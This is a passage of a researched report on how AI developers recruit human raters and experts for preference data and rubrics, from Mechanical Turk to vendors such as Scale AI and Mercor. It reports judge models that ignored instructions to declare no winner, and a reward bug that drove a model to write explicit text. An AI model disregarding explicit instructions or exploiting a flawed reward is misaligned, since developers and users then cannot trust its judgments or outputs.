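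Prolific's commercial interest is also a concern. Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any platform, describe a dispute in which researchers affiliated with Prolific rated Prolific above CloudResearch. CloudResearch's team replied that many of its quality filters had been switched off, and the Prolific group then republished with a second study that used the filters.

Shimoni and Axelrod tested Turk's own filters on more than 1,300 workers. They asked people to rate statements such as "A person who has been diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad", which an attentive reader should strongly disagree with. At least 90% of Masters answered all five of the study's checks correctly. Fewer than 20% of other workers did, and requiring a 95% approval rate made hardly any difference. The researchers also asked each question twice in different words. The average correlation between a person's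 two sets of answers was about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers recruited without any requirement. Discarding people who failed the easier checks raised the correlation for the latter group only to 0.16. Such checks remove some careless workers, but those who pass can still be unreliable.

*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) found significant inattention among 564 US workers, even though all of them were Masters with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. The two studies ran in different years and used different checks, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but a developer could not safely assume that Masters would be attentive.

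Inattentive raters weaken the preferences a reward model learns. Suppose 70% of attentive raters prefer answer A, and inattentive raters choose at random. If everyone is attentive, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores under the Bradley-Terry formula is 0.85. If only 26% are attentive, A gets 55% of the choices (0.26 × 0.7 + 0.74 × 0.5) and the gap shrinks to 0.21. The reward model still scores A higher, but the developer needs many more comparisons to be sure of that ranking. More comparisons won't help if the inattentive raters share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, because the resulting bias doesn't average out.

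Workers on two platforms can also be equally reliable and still have different preferences. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), workers compared video clips, a task closer to RLHF than a survey is. The researchers ran each test five times with new people, using vetted workers on Turk and people with good records on Prolific. Results were about equally reproducible on both platforms, and the correlation between the platforms' scores for individual clips was 0.94. But Prolific's participants gave significantly lower scores than Turk's workers to videos that froze, so a video reward model trained on their choices would presumably penalize freezing more. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) compared the platforms using economic experiments and found that Prolific's participants were nearly as consistent as people in a laboratory.

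### Workers who answer with AI

When Bai and colleagues published their paper in April 2022, ChatGPT did not exist yet, and workers could not easily hand a task to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33 to 46% of Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize a text, a task that language models are particularly good at.

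The problem was far worse on Turk by the summer of 2025. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that included some open-ended questions. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something into every written answer, or who admitted to using AI. This caught 41 of 49 people on Turk (84%) and 4 of 50 on Prolific (8%). All participants lived in the US and had approval rates above 98%, but the researchers did not require Turk's Masters qualification. About 41% of the Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or that one person was using several accounts.

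Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and some people may have admitted to it by clicking at random. Even so, a gap of 84% to 8% is too wide for a few mistaken flags to explain. Xu and Malkin also report that suspected AI users answered differently from others, and were, for instance, more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. But 41 of the 46 suspected users in the main analysis came from Turk, and nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so the difference could be due to the platform, careless clicking or AI.

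Some of the checks worked better than others:

- Suspected AI users took longer than everyone else (a median of 10 minutes against 6), although the difference was not statistically significant. A rule against suspiciously fast answers would have missed many of them.
- A reading-comprehension question that chatbots can easily answer still caught some people. Only 67% of the suspects got it right, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.
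- Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 people did. The trick will probably stop working once models or workers change.
- When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 Turk workers, the estimated share using AI fell to at least 27.5%. But 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies, and some seem to have tampered with the survey's code to get around the block.

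*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers, including 47 who had used Turk and 58 who had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs. Of the 100, 44 had seen answers that they thought AI had written. The real number is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers reported such answers more often. Of the 44, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI, the signal that failed in the drone survey. Six kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

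Chatbot use may be harder to detect in preference comparisons than in written answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better has to copy them out of the task but submits only a click, so there is no pasted text to detect or writing style to recognize. The two studies covered written answers, so they don't show how often raters do this in RLHF. When raters do, the developer pays human rates for an AI model's judgment and records it as a person's preference. Tasks like Anthropic's, in which raters also write their side of a conversation, leave at least some text to check.

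### The closure

According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), Amazon stopped accepting new Turk customers on July 30, 2026, two months before it closed the platform. Customers of two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, can no longer send labeling or review work to Turk workers. Amazon cited only an internal assessment as its reason. In The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Krista Pawloski, a worker and organizer with the advocacy group Turkopticon, describes years of decline in which many workers moved to competing platforms. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but the figure is undated, and the company did not say how many were still active.

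New preference data now has to come from elsewhere. The Next Web names Scale AI, Prolific and the recruiting firm Mercor among the companies that recruit people to train models. But Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness comparisons, so any developer can still train a reward model on choices made mostly by Turk workers.

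## Hiring through Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge

On Mechanical Turk, a developer set the conditions and got whichever workers took the task. Developers choose the raters themselves on a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, while a labeling firm such as Scale AI or Lionbridge chooses them for the developer. OpenAI tried both approaches in the three projects that led to InstructGPT, and it changed the arrangement each time.

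### Two ways to hire

On Upwork, a developer posts a job, reads the applications and hires freelancers, whose profiles show a country, an hourly rate and reviews from earlier clients. The developer agrees on pay with each freelancer and can end the contract, while Upwork handles the payments for a fee. If the profiles are honest, the developer knows roughly who is doing the work. The developer also has to answer questions, check work and replace people who leave.

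A labeling firm sells either finished labels or the time of a team it manages. The developer supplies instructions, examples and the answers to compare. The firm handles the rest, including training the raters and checking the quality of their work, and the developer may never learn the raters' names.

| | Freelance marketplace | Labeling firm |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer picks and dismisses each rater | The vendor picks; the developer can write requirements into the contract |
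| Cost | Raters' pay, the platform's fee and a lot of the developer's own time | Raters' pay and the vendor's margin, usually with less of the developer's time |
| Speed | Slow to start, because every hire takes effort | Fast, because the vendor already has a workforce |
| Contact with raters | Direct | Mostly through the vendor's staff |
| Knowledge of raters' background | Partly visible in profiles | Little, unless the developer arranges a survey |

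A developer can negotiate exceptions to most of these tendencies. A vendor supplied raters in the US for *LaMDA* (2022), a Google chatbot, but Google's researchers still surveyed the raters' demographics and published the results.

Vendors are hardest to replace when a project needs many kinds of people at once. *MENLO* (2025) studied whether models' answers read like a native speaker's, and a vendor supplied three raters for each of its 47 languages. The vendor verified the raters' identity and location and, where possible, recruited them in places where people commonly use the language. Finding the same people through individual job posts would have taken far longer. The researchers also hired and closely trained an expert of their own for each of 43 languages. Comparing the experts' ratings with those of the vendor's raters exposed serious errors and blind spots.

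### 2019: buying labels from Scale AI

OpenAI began by getting raters' comparisons from a vendor, Scale AI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used them to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Through an API, OpenAI's program sent Scale a text with four possible answers and received a number from 0 to 3 identifying the answer a rater had picked.

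The researchers explained each task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 examples. Scale then screened its freelancers through a process that customers don't normally see. It taught each task to a small group of trusted raters and collected questions that several of them answered the same way. It mixed those questions in with the real ones it gave to a larger group of freelancers, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

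The researchers also wanted labels continuously during training, so that raters always judged the model's latest output. They designed their software to keep at least 1,000 requests waiting with Scale. Scale had to rework its quality checks to keep up. Even then, by the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Scale's raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human-written summary for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

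Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for why raters favored copied sentences. The first is that raters were following their instructions, which told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The second is that some raters were mainly checking whether a summary matched the text, because that is quick to do. The researchers thought the first explanation could not account for how strongly raters preferred copied summaries to human-written ones. Scale's raters also agreed with the researchers only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Whatever the reason, the researchers had paid for judgments of something other than the quality they had in mind, and they failed to detect the problem in time to correct it.

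An accident during the project shows the risk of this lack of contact. A programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever raters liked least. The researchers had instructed raters to mark down sexually explicit text, and the model was soon writing nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

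### 2020: three suppliers and a shared chat room

In the next project, on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues designed the data collection to avoid the earlier problems. They stopped collecting labels during training and instead sent raters large batches, which left time for checking. They also worked with the raters directly.

OpenAI's researchers hired raters through Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge, a translation company that also offered data labeling. They had previously reached Scale's raters through an API, but now all the raters worked on a website that OpenAI had built. Each rater had a separate profile, so the researchers could assign different comparisons to different people and track each person's work. Raters could note concerns about a question on the site, discuss hard cases in a chat room and come to office hours. They could sometimes also talk through disagreements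 with a researcher on a video call.

OpenAI paid these raters by the hour, so they didn't earn more by just checking for copied sentences and moving on. Ziegler and colleagues didn't report how Scale paid its freelancers in 2019.

The new arrangement seems to have worked, since raters now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. At least for Reddit posts, they also rated simple copied extracts poorly, whereas raters in 2019 had preferred the opening sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Part of this difference may come from the data, because the researchers had kept only posts with human summaries of a certain length.

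The 2020 raters still preferred a news article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. This time the researchers checked the result by hand and mostly agreed with the raters. This makes it more likely that the Scale raters of 2019 had judged at least the news summaries sensibly, and that the human-written ones were not very good.

Keeping in close contact with raters was expensive. The training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time and much of the researchers' time. If raters spent 5,000 hours on it, each comparison took between four and five minutes. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries, so they could not test whether comparisons were the better use of the money.

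Feedback, office hours and video calls also affected whose preferences the model learned, because they pulled the raters toward the researchers' idea of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues openly aimed for summaries that were good by their own judgment, writing, "we hire labelers to do the comparisons for us". Relying on the researchers' judgment is fairly harmless for summaries. They warned that it would probably be wrong for tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave, and that developers should then hire raters from the groups the model affects.

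### 2022: forty contractors for InstructGPT

Rating for InstructGPT was a task of that kind, because raters dealt with almost anything OpenAI's customers might type, including controversial and sensitive topics. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used a screening test to choose people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. They could not hire by demographic criteria, so the test was as close as they came to the earlier recommendation.

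The researchers found about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They no longer used Lionbridge and gave no reason. They kept the chat room and the close collaboration, and deliberately kept the team small because a few full-time contractors are easier to stay in touch with.

These contractors had more ways to influence the model than earlier raters did. Besides ranking answers, they wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They also wrote roughly a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training data, so they partly decided which requests the training covered.

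In three years, OpenAI went from buying anonymous judgments to working with a team it knew. Scale took part in all three projects, so the choice of supplier explains little of that change. Who trained the raters, who could talk to them and whose software they used mattered more, and a developer that reports only "we used Scale AI" omits most of this.

### What the surveys can tell us

Ziegler and colleagues published nothing about their raters' backgrounds. For the two later projects, OpenAI ran voluntary, anonymous surveys.

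| | Summarization, 2020 (21 respondents) | InstructGPT, 2022 (19 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 0% | 22% |
| Other nationalities | One person from each of 5 countries | One person from each of 7 countries |
| White (ethnicity) | 43% | 32% |
| Southeast Asian (ethnicity) | 24% | 53% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Younger raters | 43% aged 20–29 | 74% aged 18–34 |
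| University degree | 86% | 89% |

Americans seem to have gone from the largest group to a small minority, but the percentages represent very few people. They fit 20 answers to the nationality question in 2020 and 18 in 2022, which means that the number of Americans fell from nine to three. If both sets of answers were random draws from the same pool, a difference at least this large would occur a little less than one time in ten.

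Raters chose whether to reply, so the answers weren't a random sample either. About half of the InstructGPT team replied. Americans could have made up anywhere from about 8% of the team, if nobody who left out their nationality was American, to about 63%, if everyone who did was. The 2020 survey has the same weakness. Stiennon and colleagues thanked 36 contractors by name, so at least 15 did not take part.

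OpenAI also didn't break its survey results down by supplier. The raters from Upwork might have been mostly American and those from Scale mostly Filipino, or the other way around. A developer that wanted to copy the team, or avoid its skew, couldn't tell from the surveys which supplier to use. Like Anthropic's survey, OpenAI's counted raters rather than the comparisons they made, so a few busy raters may have supplied most of the data.

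The 52.6% of respondents recorded as Southeast Asian were reporting their ethnicity, so the figure doesn't show that half of the raters lived in Southeast Asia. Ten people chose that category, but only four had a Southeast Asian nationality, all of them Filipino. The list of ethnicities had no South Asian option, so the four Bangladeshis and the one Indian probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest match.

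Ouyang and colleagues described their raters as mostly living in the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos together made up only seven of the 18 who gave a nationality. The description may still be right if the raters who didn't give a nationality came mainly from those two places, or if the researchers counted Bangladesh as part of Southeast Asia. They also put the share under 35 at 75%, rounded from 14 people out of 19.

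There were too few respondents to support more than a cautious description of the team. Both groups of respondents were young and highly educated, and both included many people from countries with much lower wages than the US. Neither group resembled the American public or the world's population.

### Why this kind of pool

OpenAI's researchers didn't explain why so many raters came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, but pay, language and working hours are the likely reasons.

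An hourly rate that few Americans with a degree would accept can be a good wage elsewhere. A rater paid $10 an hour would earn less than California's minimum wage but several times the minimum in Manila. Recruiters who offer one rate worldwide will therefore get their most qualified applicants from places where that rate buys the most. OpenAI's satisfaction survey of its InstructGPT raters is at least consistent with this. Of the 19 who answered, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, though unhappy raters may have left or ignored the survey.

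Low wages alone would draw applicants from most of the world, but the work also required good English because at least 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. Raters were generally supposed to skip what they weren't qualified to judge, though some used a translation service for simple prompts in other languages. English is an official language of the Philippines and is used in much of its higher education. In Bangladesh, many graduates know English well enough to work for foreign clients. People who spoke only Spanish or Indonesian had little chance of getting the job, even though the model would later answer questions in their languages.

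The best time zone for raters depends on how the developer works. Manila is 15 or 16 hours ahead of San Francisco, so raters there can finish a batch by morning if a researcher sends it in the evening. Continuous labeling, as in 2019, needs people who are awake while the researchers sleep. Office hours and video calls suit raters in the Americas or people willing to work at night, as many Filipinos already do in call centers that serve the US. A developer that wants close contact may narrow its pool of raters without intending to.

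Nobody has tested how much each of these factors contributed. Together they would select people who write good English, have a degree and can earn more by rating than in other local jobs. Such people may judge an explanation of photosynthesis as an American user would, but they might well differ from that user on how directly to criticize a boss or how much to give a relative in debt. Americans who take this kind of work might differ from that user too.

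### Local firms in China and Poland

Developers outside the US have also used vendors. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of judgments on harmful and helpful answers, researchers working under Peking University's oversight hired a Chinese labeling firm called AIJet Data. The firm assembled 70 full-time raters from a pool of about 200, all of whom had passed a national English exam for college students. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a related project that trained models to be helpful within safety limits, appears to have used the same team. The researchers considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork for that project but preferred a local firm because they could sign legal agreements and meet face to face.

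AIJet recruited and managed the raters, collected their questions and checked their work before passing it on. The researchers met the firm's staff but did not deal with the raters directly. They controlled the work mainly through the contract, under which they inspected at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. In the first two weeks they rejected everything, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings.

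The researchers had asked raters to decide whether an answer was safe and to rank it for helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time. Raters and researchers disagreed about what "harmless" meant when the question itself was harmful, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control, so the low agreement was not due only to carelessness. The researchers then split the task in two, and raters answered a series of yes-or-no questions about 14 kinds of harm before ranking the answers. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90%.

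A vendor that gets paid only when its labels match the researchers' has a strong incentive to teach its raters the researchers' standard. The raters' own views then affect mainly the cases that the standard leaves open. The researchers did not demand full agreement, partly because they thought it might add more of their own bias.

They also admitted that the raters' similar cultural backgrounds could give a narrow picture of human preferences, and planned to add raters from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. But *Safe RLHF*, published three months later, still used the local firm. Its model answered in English, a second language for its raters in China.

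The raters earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55 but only about half of California's at the time. The researchers had agreed to pay AIJet more than the usual price so that it could hire better-qualified people.

About 40% of the raters for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, were researchers and trained specialists from the consortium that built the models. The rest came through KODA.AI, a firm that won the contract in a competitive tender. These outside raters had varied academic and professional backgrounds, but they handled only neutral prompts, such as creative writing, factual questions and queries about official procedures. The consortium's own raters handled the more sensitive prompts, where a wider range of views would have mattered most.

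## Hiring experts through data vendors

OpenAI screened its contractors for InstructGPT on how they handled sensitive text rather than on what they had studied. Models have since become good enough that a layperson often can't tell whether an answer about a drug interaction or a merger contract is right, and vendors now compete to supply physicians, lawyers and engineers who can. Many of these experts now write the criteria that another model uses to grade thousands of answers, instead of choosing between two answers themselves.

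### The market in late 2026

Scale AI now runs two worker platforms, Outlier and Remotasks, and Surge AI runs another, DataAnnotation. Their competitors include micro1 and Mercor. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiter of overseas engineers and changed its business after AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. By June 2026 its gross revenue was roughly $2 billion a year, according to the Turkish news site bianet.

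Most figures for the size of the workforce come from the companies, which count different things. Mercor claims that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and Scale AI that it has more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, puts its network at more than 100,000, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on experts' pay. The same article, citing Fast Company, puts Surge's workforce in the hundreds of thousands. A network can include people who signed up once and never got a task, so only Mercor's weekly figure gives much indication of how many people are working.

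Pay figures also depend heavily on their source. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* report the rates vendors advertise. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, reports the pay its researchers offered as customers of Surge. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports what workers said they earned.

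| Hourly pay | For whom | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Civil rights attorneys | Adverts (PYMNTS) |
| $300 | Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI (median, jobs open to US residents) | Adverts (AITraining.jobs) |
| $250 | Experts in mathematics and other subjects, through Surge AI | The customer (*Multimodal RewardBench*) |
| $111 | Average at Mercor | The company (Dagens PS) |
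| $31 | Average AI trainer | Mercor's summary of job-site data (Dagens PS) |
| $24 | Law, medicine and finance at Volga Partners (median, jobs open to US residents) | Adverts (AITraining.jobs) |
| $15 | US data workers (median) | Survey (Communications Workers of America) |

A high rate doesn't guarantee a high income, because the work isn't steady. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or 1.2 hours of work a day at the company's average rate, which is a little over eight hours a week.

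### From advertisement to cancellation

The feature from The Verge and New York Magazine draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a former journalist called Katya (a pseudonym), had moved into content marketing and lost that work to ChatGPT. A LinkedIn post offering copywriting work from $45 an hour led her to Mercor's site, where she was told to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she got another invitation and did the interview. Melvin had a man's voice and no face, and its questions were about details of her résumé.

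Besides assessing knowledge, the software used in these interviews measures filler words, speaking speed and enunciation, according to bianet. Fluent speakers aren't necessarily good judges of answers, and a careful expert who speaks slowly in a second language may be rejected. Applicants with doctorates have complained on Reddit that they can't see why some people get contracts and others don't. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, but the rate could be low simply because many people apply.

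Katya's offer arrived weeks after the interview. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people on Slack who were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Two days later they paused the project, and within days they canceled it.

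The next job came with 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening. She rated conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English, and they might well have judged the tone differently from someone Mercor had first approached as a copywriter. A third project was like the first, but she also had to find questions the model would get wrong, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

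Time limits can affect the data as well as the workers. One retail specialist had eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for questions that a model would fail, and had another chatbot rewrite them to sound human. The vendors forbid this, and a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some workers using AI. Experts can evidently substitute a chatbot's judgment for their own, just as Mechanical Turk workers did, and a developer that pays $100 an hour loses more money when they do.

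People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to reporters, so these accounts don't show how common such treatment is. But the complaints have reached the courts. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive monitoring.

Sudden starts and stops in the work probably also affect which experts stay. A physician who is between jobs can take new tasks as soon as they appear on Slack, while one with a full clinic can't. So even if the experts in a vendor's pool have real credentials, they may differ from most people in their profession, for example in how recently they have practiced.

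### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

The lists Katya wrote are rubrics, which an AI judge uses to grade a model's answers during training. Developers want rubrics for work such as financial analysis or advertising, where no program can check whether the result is good.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt had its own list of 7 to 20 items, which the researchers labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives a common way to turn such a list into a score:

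score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of all positive weights)

Criteria for faults have negative weights. Take the user who wonders whether to borrow money to save a brother's shop, and suppose a debt adviser writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what different loans would cost | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains what happens to the household if the shop closes | 3 | No | Yes |
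| Is easy to follow | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Pressures the user to borrow | −4 | No | No |

Answer A scores 7 out of 10 and answer B scores 5. If a second adviser swapped the first two weights, B would score 7 and A 5. The two advisers could agree on every "yes" and "no" in the table and still train the model to prefer different answers.

A rubric also gives its writer more influence than a preference comparison gives a rater. The reward model combines a rater's choice between two answers with tens of thousands of other choices, whereas a rubric sets the standard for every answer the model gives to that prompt during training. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of five passes, so an automated judge applied every criterion about 40 times, making some 95,000 decisions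 for about $12. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human comparison, the same number of human judgments would have cost at least $95,000.

On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30, and answers became a third shorter. A check with a different judge model also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive, so part of the gain may be specific to the first judge model.

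A rubric project can have several hundred writers, as Katya's did, but each prompt may have only one writer and a reviewer or two, and nobody outvotes a writer with an unusual view of what matters. Sometimes a very small group helps set the standards. Mercor's APEX benchmark tests models on 200 tasks from banking, law, consulting and medicine, and Fortune (2025) names four eminent advisers who helped design its rubrics, including former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. APEX is used to evaluate models, not train them, but developers who want a high score have a reason to train toward its standards.

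Models can also write the rubrics. Human-written rubrics were scarce in medicine and science, so *Rubrics as Rewards* used OpenAI models to derive rubrics from reference answers. In such a project, experts influence the result only if they wrote the reference answers.

The judge matters too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges on medical and scientific rubrics, and the choice of judge alone made a substantial difference to its test scores. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a research assistant, reports that in its developers' experience a good rubric often did more than a strong judge to align grades with those of human experts. These findings don't conflict, because Liu and colleagues measured how well the trained model performed, while the Step-DeepResearch team measured whether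 the judge agreed with experts.

Many rubrics don't settle what should happen when one answer is better on some criteria and worse on others. To find out what judges do then, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, told six open models which of two answers was ahead on each of five criteria and instructed them to declare no winner if the criteria conflicted. The models named one anyway in 9 to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model kept its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Each time, it had picked the answer ahead on more criteria, although the instructions ruled out majority voting.

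Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But when OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged full answers under a rubric that had no rule for the trade-off, it picked a winner in 29.8% of 400 conflicts without stating how it had weighed the criteria. If a judge simply counts the criteria each answer meets, an expert who lists three about accuracy and one about kindness has made accuracy three times as important, perhaps without meaning to.

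### Do experts judge differently?

Vendors charge more for experts on the assumption that their judgments differ from other people's, or are at least more often right. The best public data for testing whether they differ is MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a pool of 227 raters, from which two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each comparison.

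In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons.

The 9.2% disagreement is limited evidence that expertise makes a difference, because experts and crowdworkers with identical tastes could disagree that often by chance. Suppose 80% of people in both groups preferred the same answer in every pair. Two people from the same group would then both pick the popular answer 64% of the time and both pick the other one 4% of the time. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers would still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. To show that expertise makes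 a difference, someone would have to shuffle the raters between the two groups and see whether the disagreement fell.

Jha also had three AI judges rate a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. This is some evidence that the groups differ, and a reason for caution about substituting AI judges for experts. Jha first attributed the gap to noise, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge showed the smallest gap.

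Raters with graduate degrees probably still prefer longer answers. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found that when one MultiPref answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, raters who chose a winner picked the longer one about 73% of the time. They didn't separate experts from crowdworkers. But if the experts had made half the choices and been indifferent to length, the crowdworkers would have had to pick the longer answer about 96% of the time. Training on these choices made a small model's answers a third longer. Some of the longer answers were surely better, so the preference for them isn't all bias.

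MultiPref's raters also said which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. In 2,707 comparisons, a rater put one answer ahead on at least one of these criteria and behind on none. Pan and colleagues found that the rater's overall choice failed to match these ratings in only 0.6% of those comparisons. When Pan and colleagues used other raters' average scores to predict the same person's choice, the prediction was wrong 28.8% of the time. These raters disagreed about which answer was more helpful or truthful, so a rule for weighing the criteria would not have made them agree.

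*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger dataset, built for the chip company NVIDIA, with more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and a firm called Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters for other languages had to be fluent in them.

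Scale's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often saw only a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to be decisive, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. Raters for an earlier NVIDIA dataset, whose prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, were similarly cautious, which supports the second explanation. Specialists and ordinary raters didn't judge the same answers, so the project can't show what the specialists added.

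Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart, because they thought the task was too subjective or raters had missed something. Agreement in the finished data is very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filter. Dropping such pairs makes sense for a chemistry question, where at least one rater is probably wrong, but for the question about the brother's shop it removes the cases in which people's values differ.

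The debt adviser's expertise in loans doesn't determine what should matter most to a household, so a developer could have the adviser write the factual criteria and ask the people affected to set the weights. In a similar proposal by Pan and colleagues, stakeholders choose the criteria and the permitted trade-offs, and the evaluator declares any further assumption needed to pick a winner.

### Surveys of the workers

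Vendors advertise their most impressive recruits, but surveys of the wider workforce find low pay and unpaid waiting. In a study for the Communications Workers of America, the union's Alphabet branch and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid when no tasks were available.

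In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Raters under such pressure have good reason to judge by whatever is quickest to check, as some of Scale's freelancers may have done in 2019.

The union campaigns on these conditions, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to answer, so the true percentages could be lower. The sample also covers data work in general, and includes one participant who rates the quality of Google search results. We therefore can't infer from the figures what a typical chatbot rater earns, let alone a physician at Mercor.

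*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 30 annotators in Latin America, conducted between May and August 2025. Mushro, who is affiliated with the data firm Sapien AI, recruited them through online platforms, messaging groups and referrals. Women made up 68.8% of respondents, which matches 11 out of 16 people but no whole number out of 30, so some participants probably skipped the question. Almost everyone who came through Mechanical Turk and the survey platform Qualtrics was a man, so the recruitment channel seems to have determined much of the gender balance in this small sample.

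Mushro also reports that customers prefer European Spanish to Latin American varieties, and that recordings from Spain can pay more than three times as much. If developers buy judgments of written Spanish in the same way, a model could learn to treat Spain's usage as correct for the whole language.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about which vendors they use or what they ask them for. Chalkidis checked the documentation of each of the six model families for answers to the same ten questions. The questions covered who sets the objectives and what happens when they conflict, how the developer hires and prepares raters, and how much preference data it collects, filters, uses and publishes.

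| Model family | What the documents disclose about recruiting raters |
|---|---|
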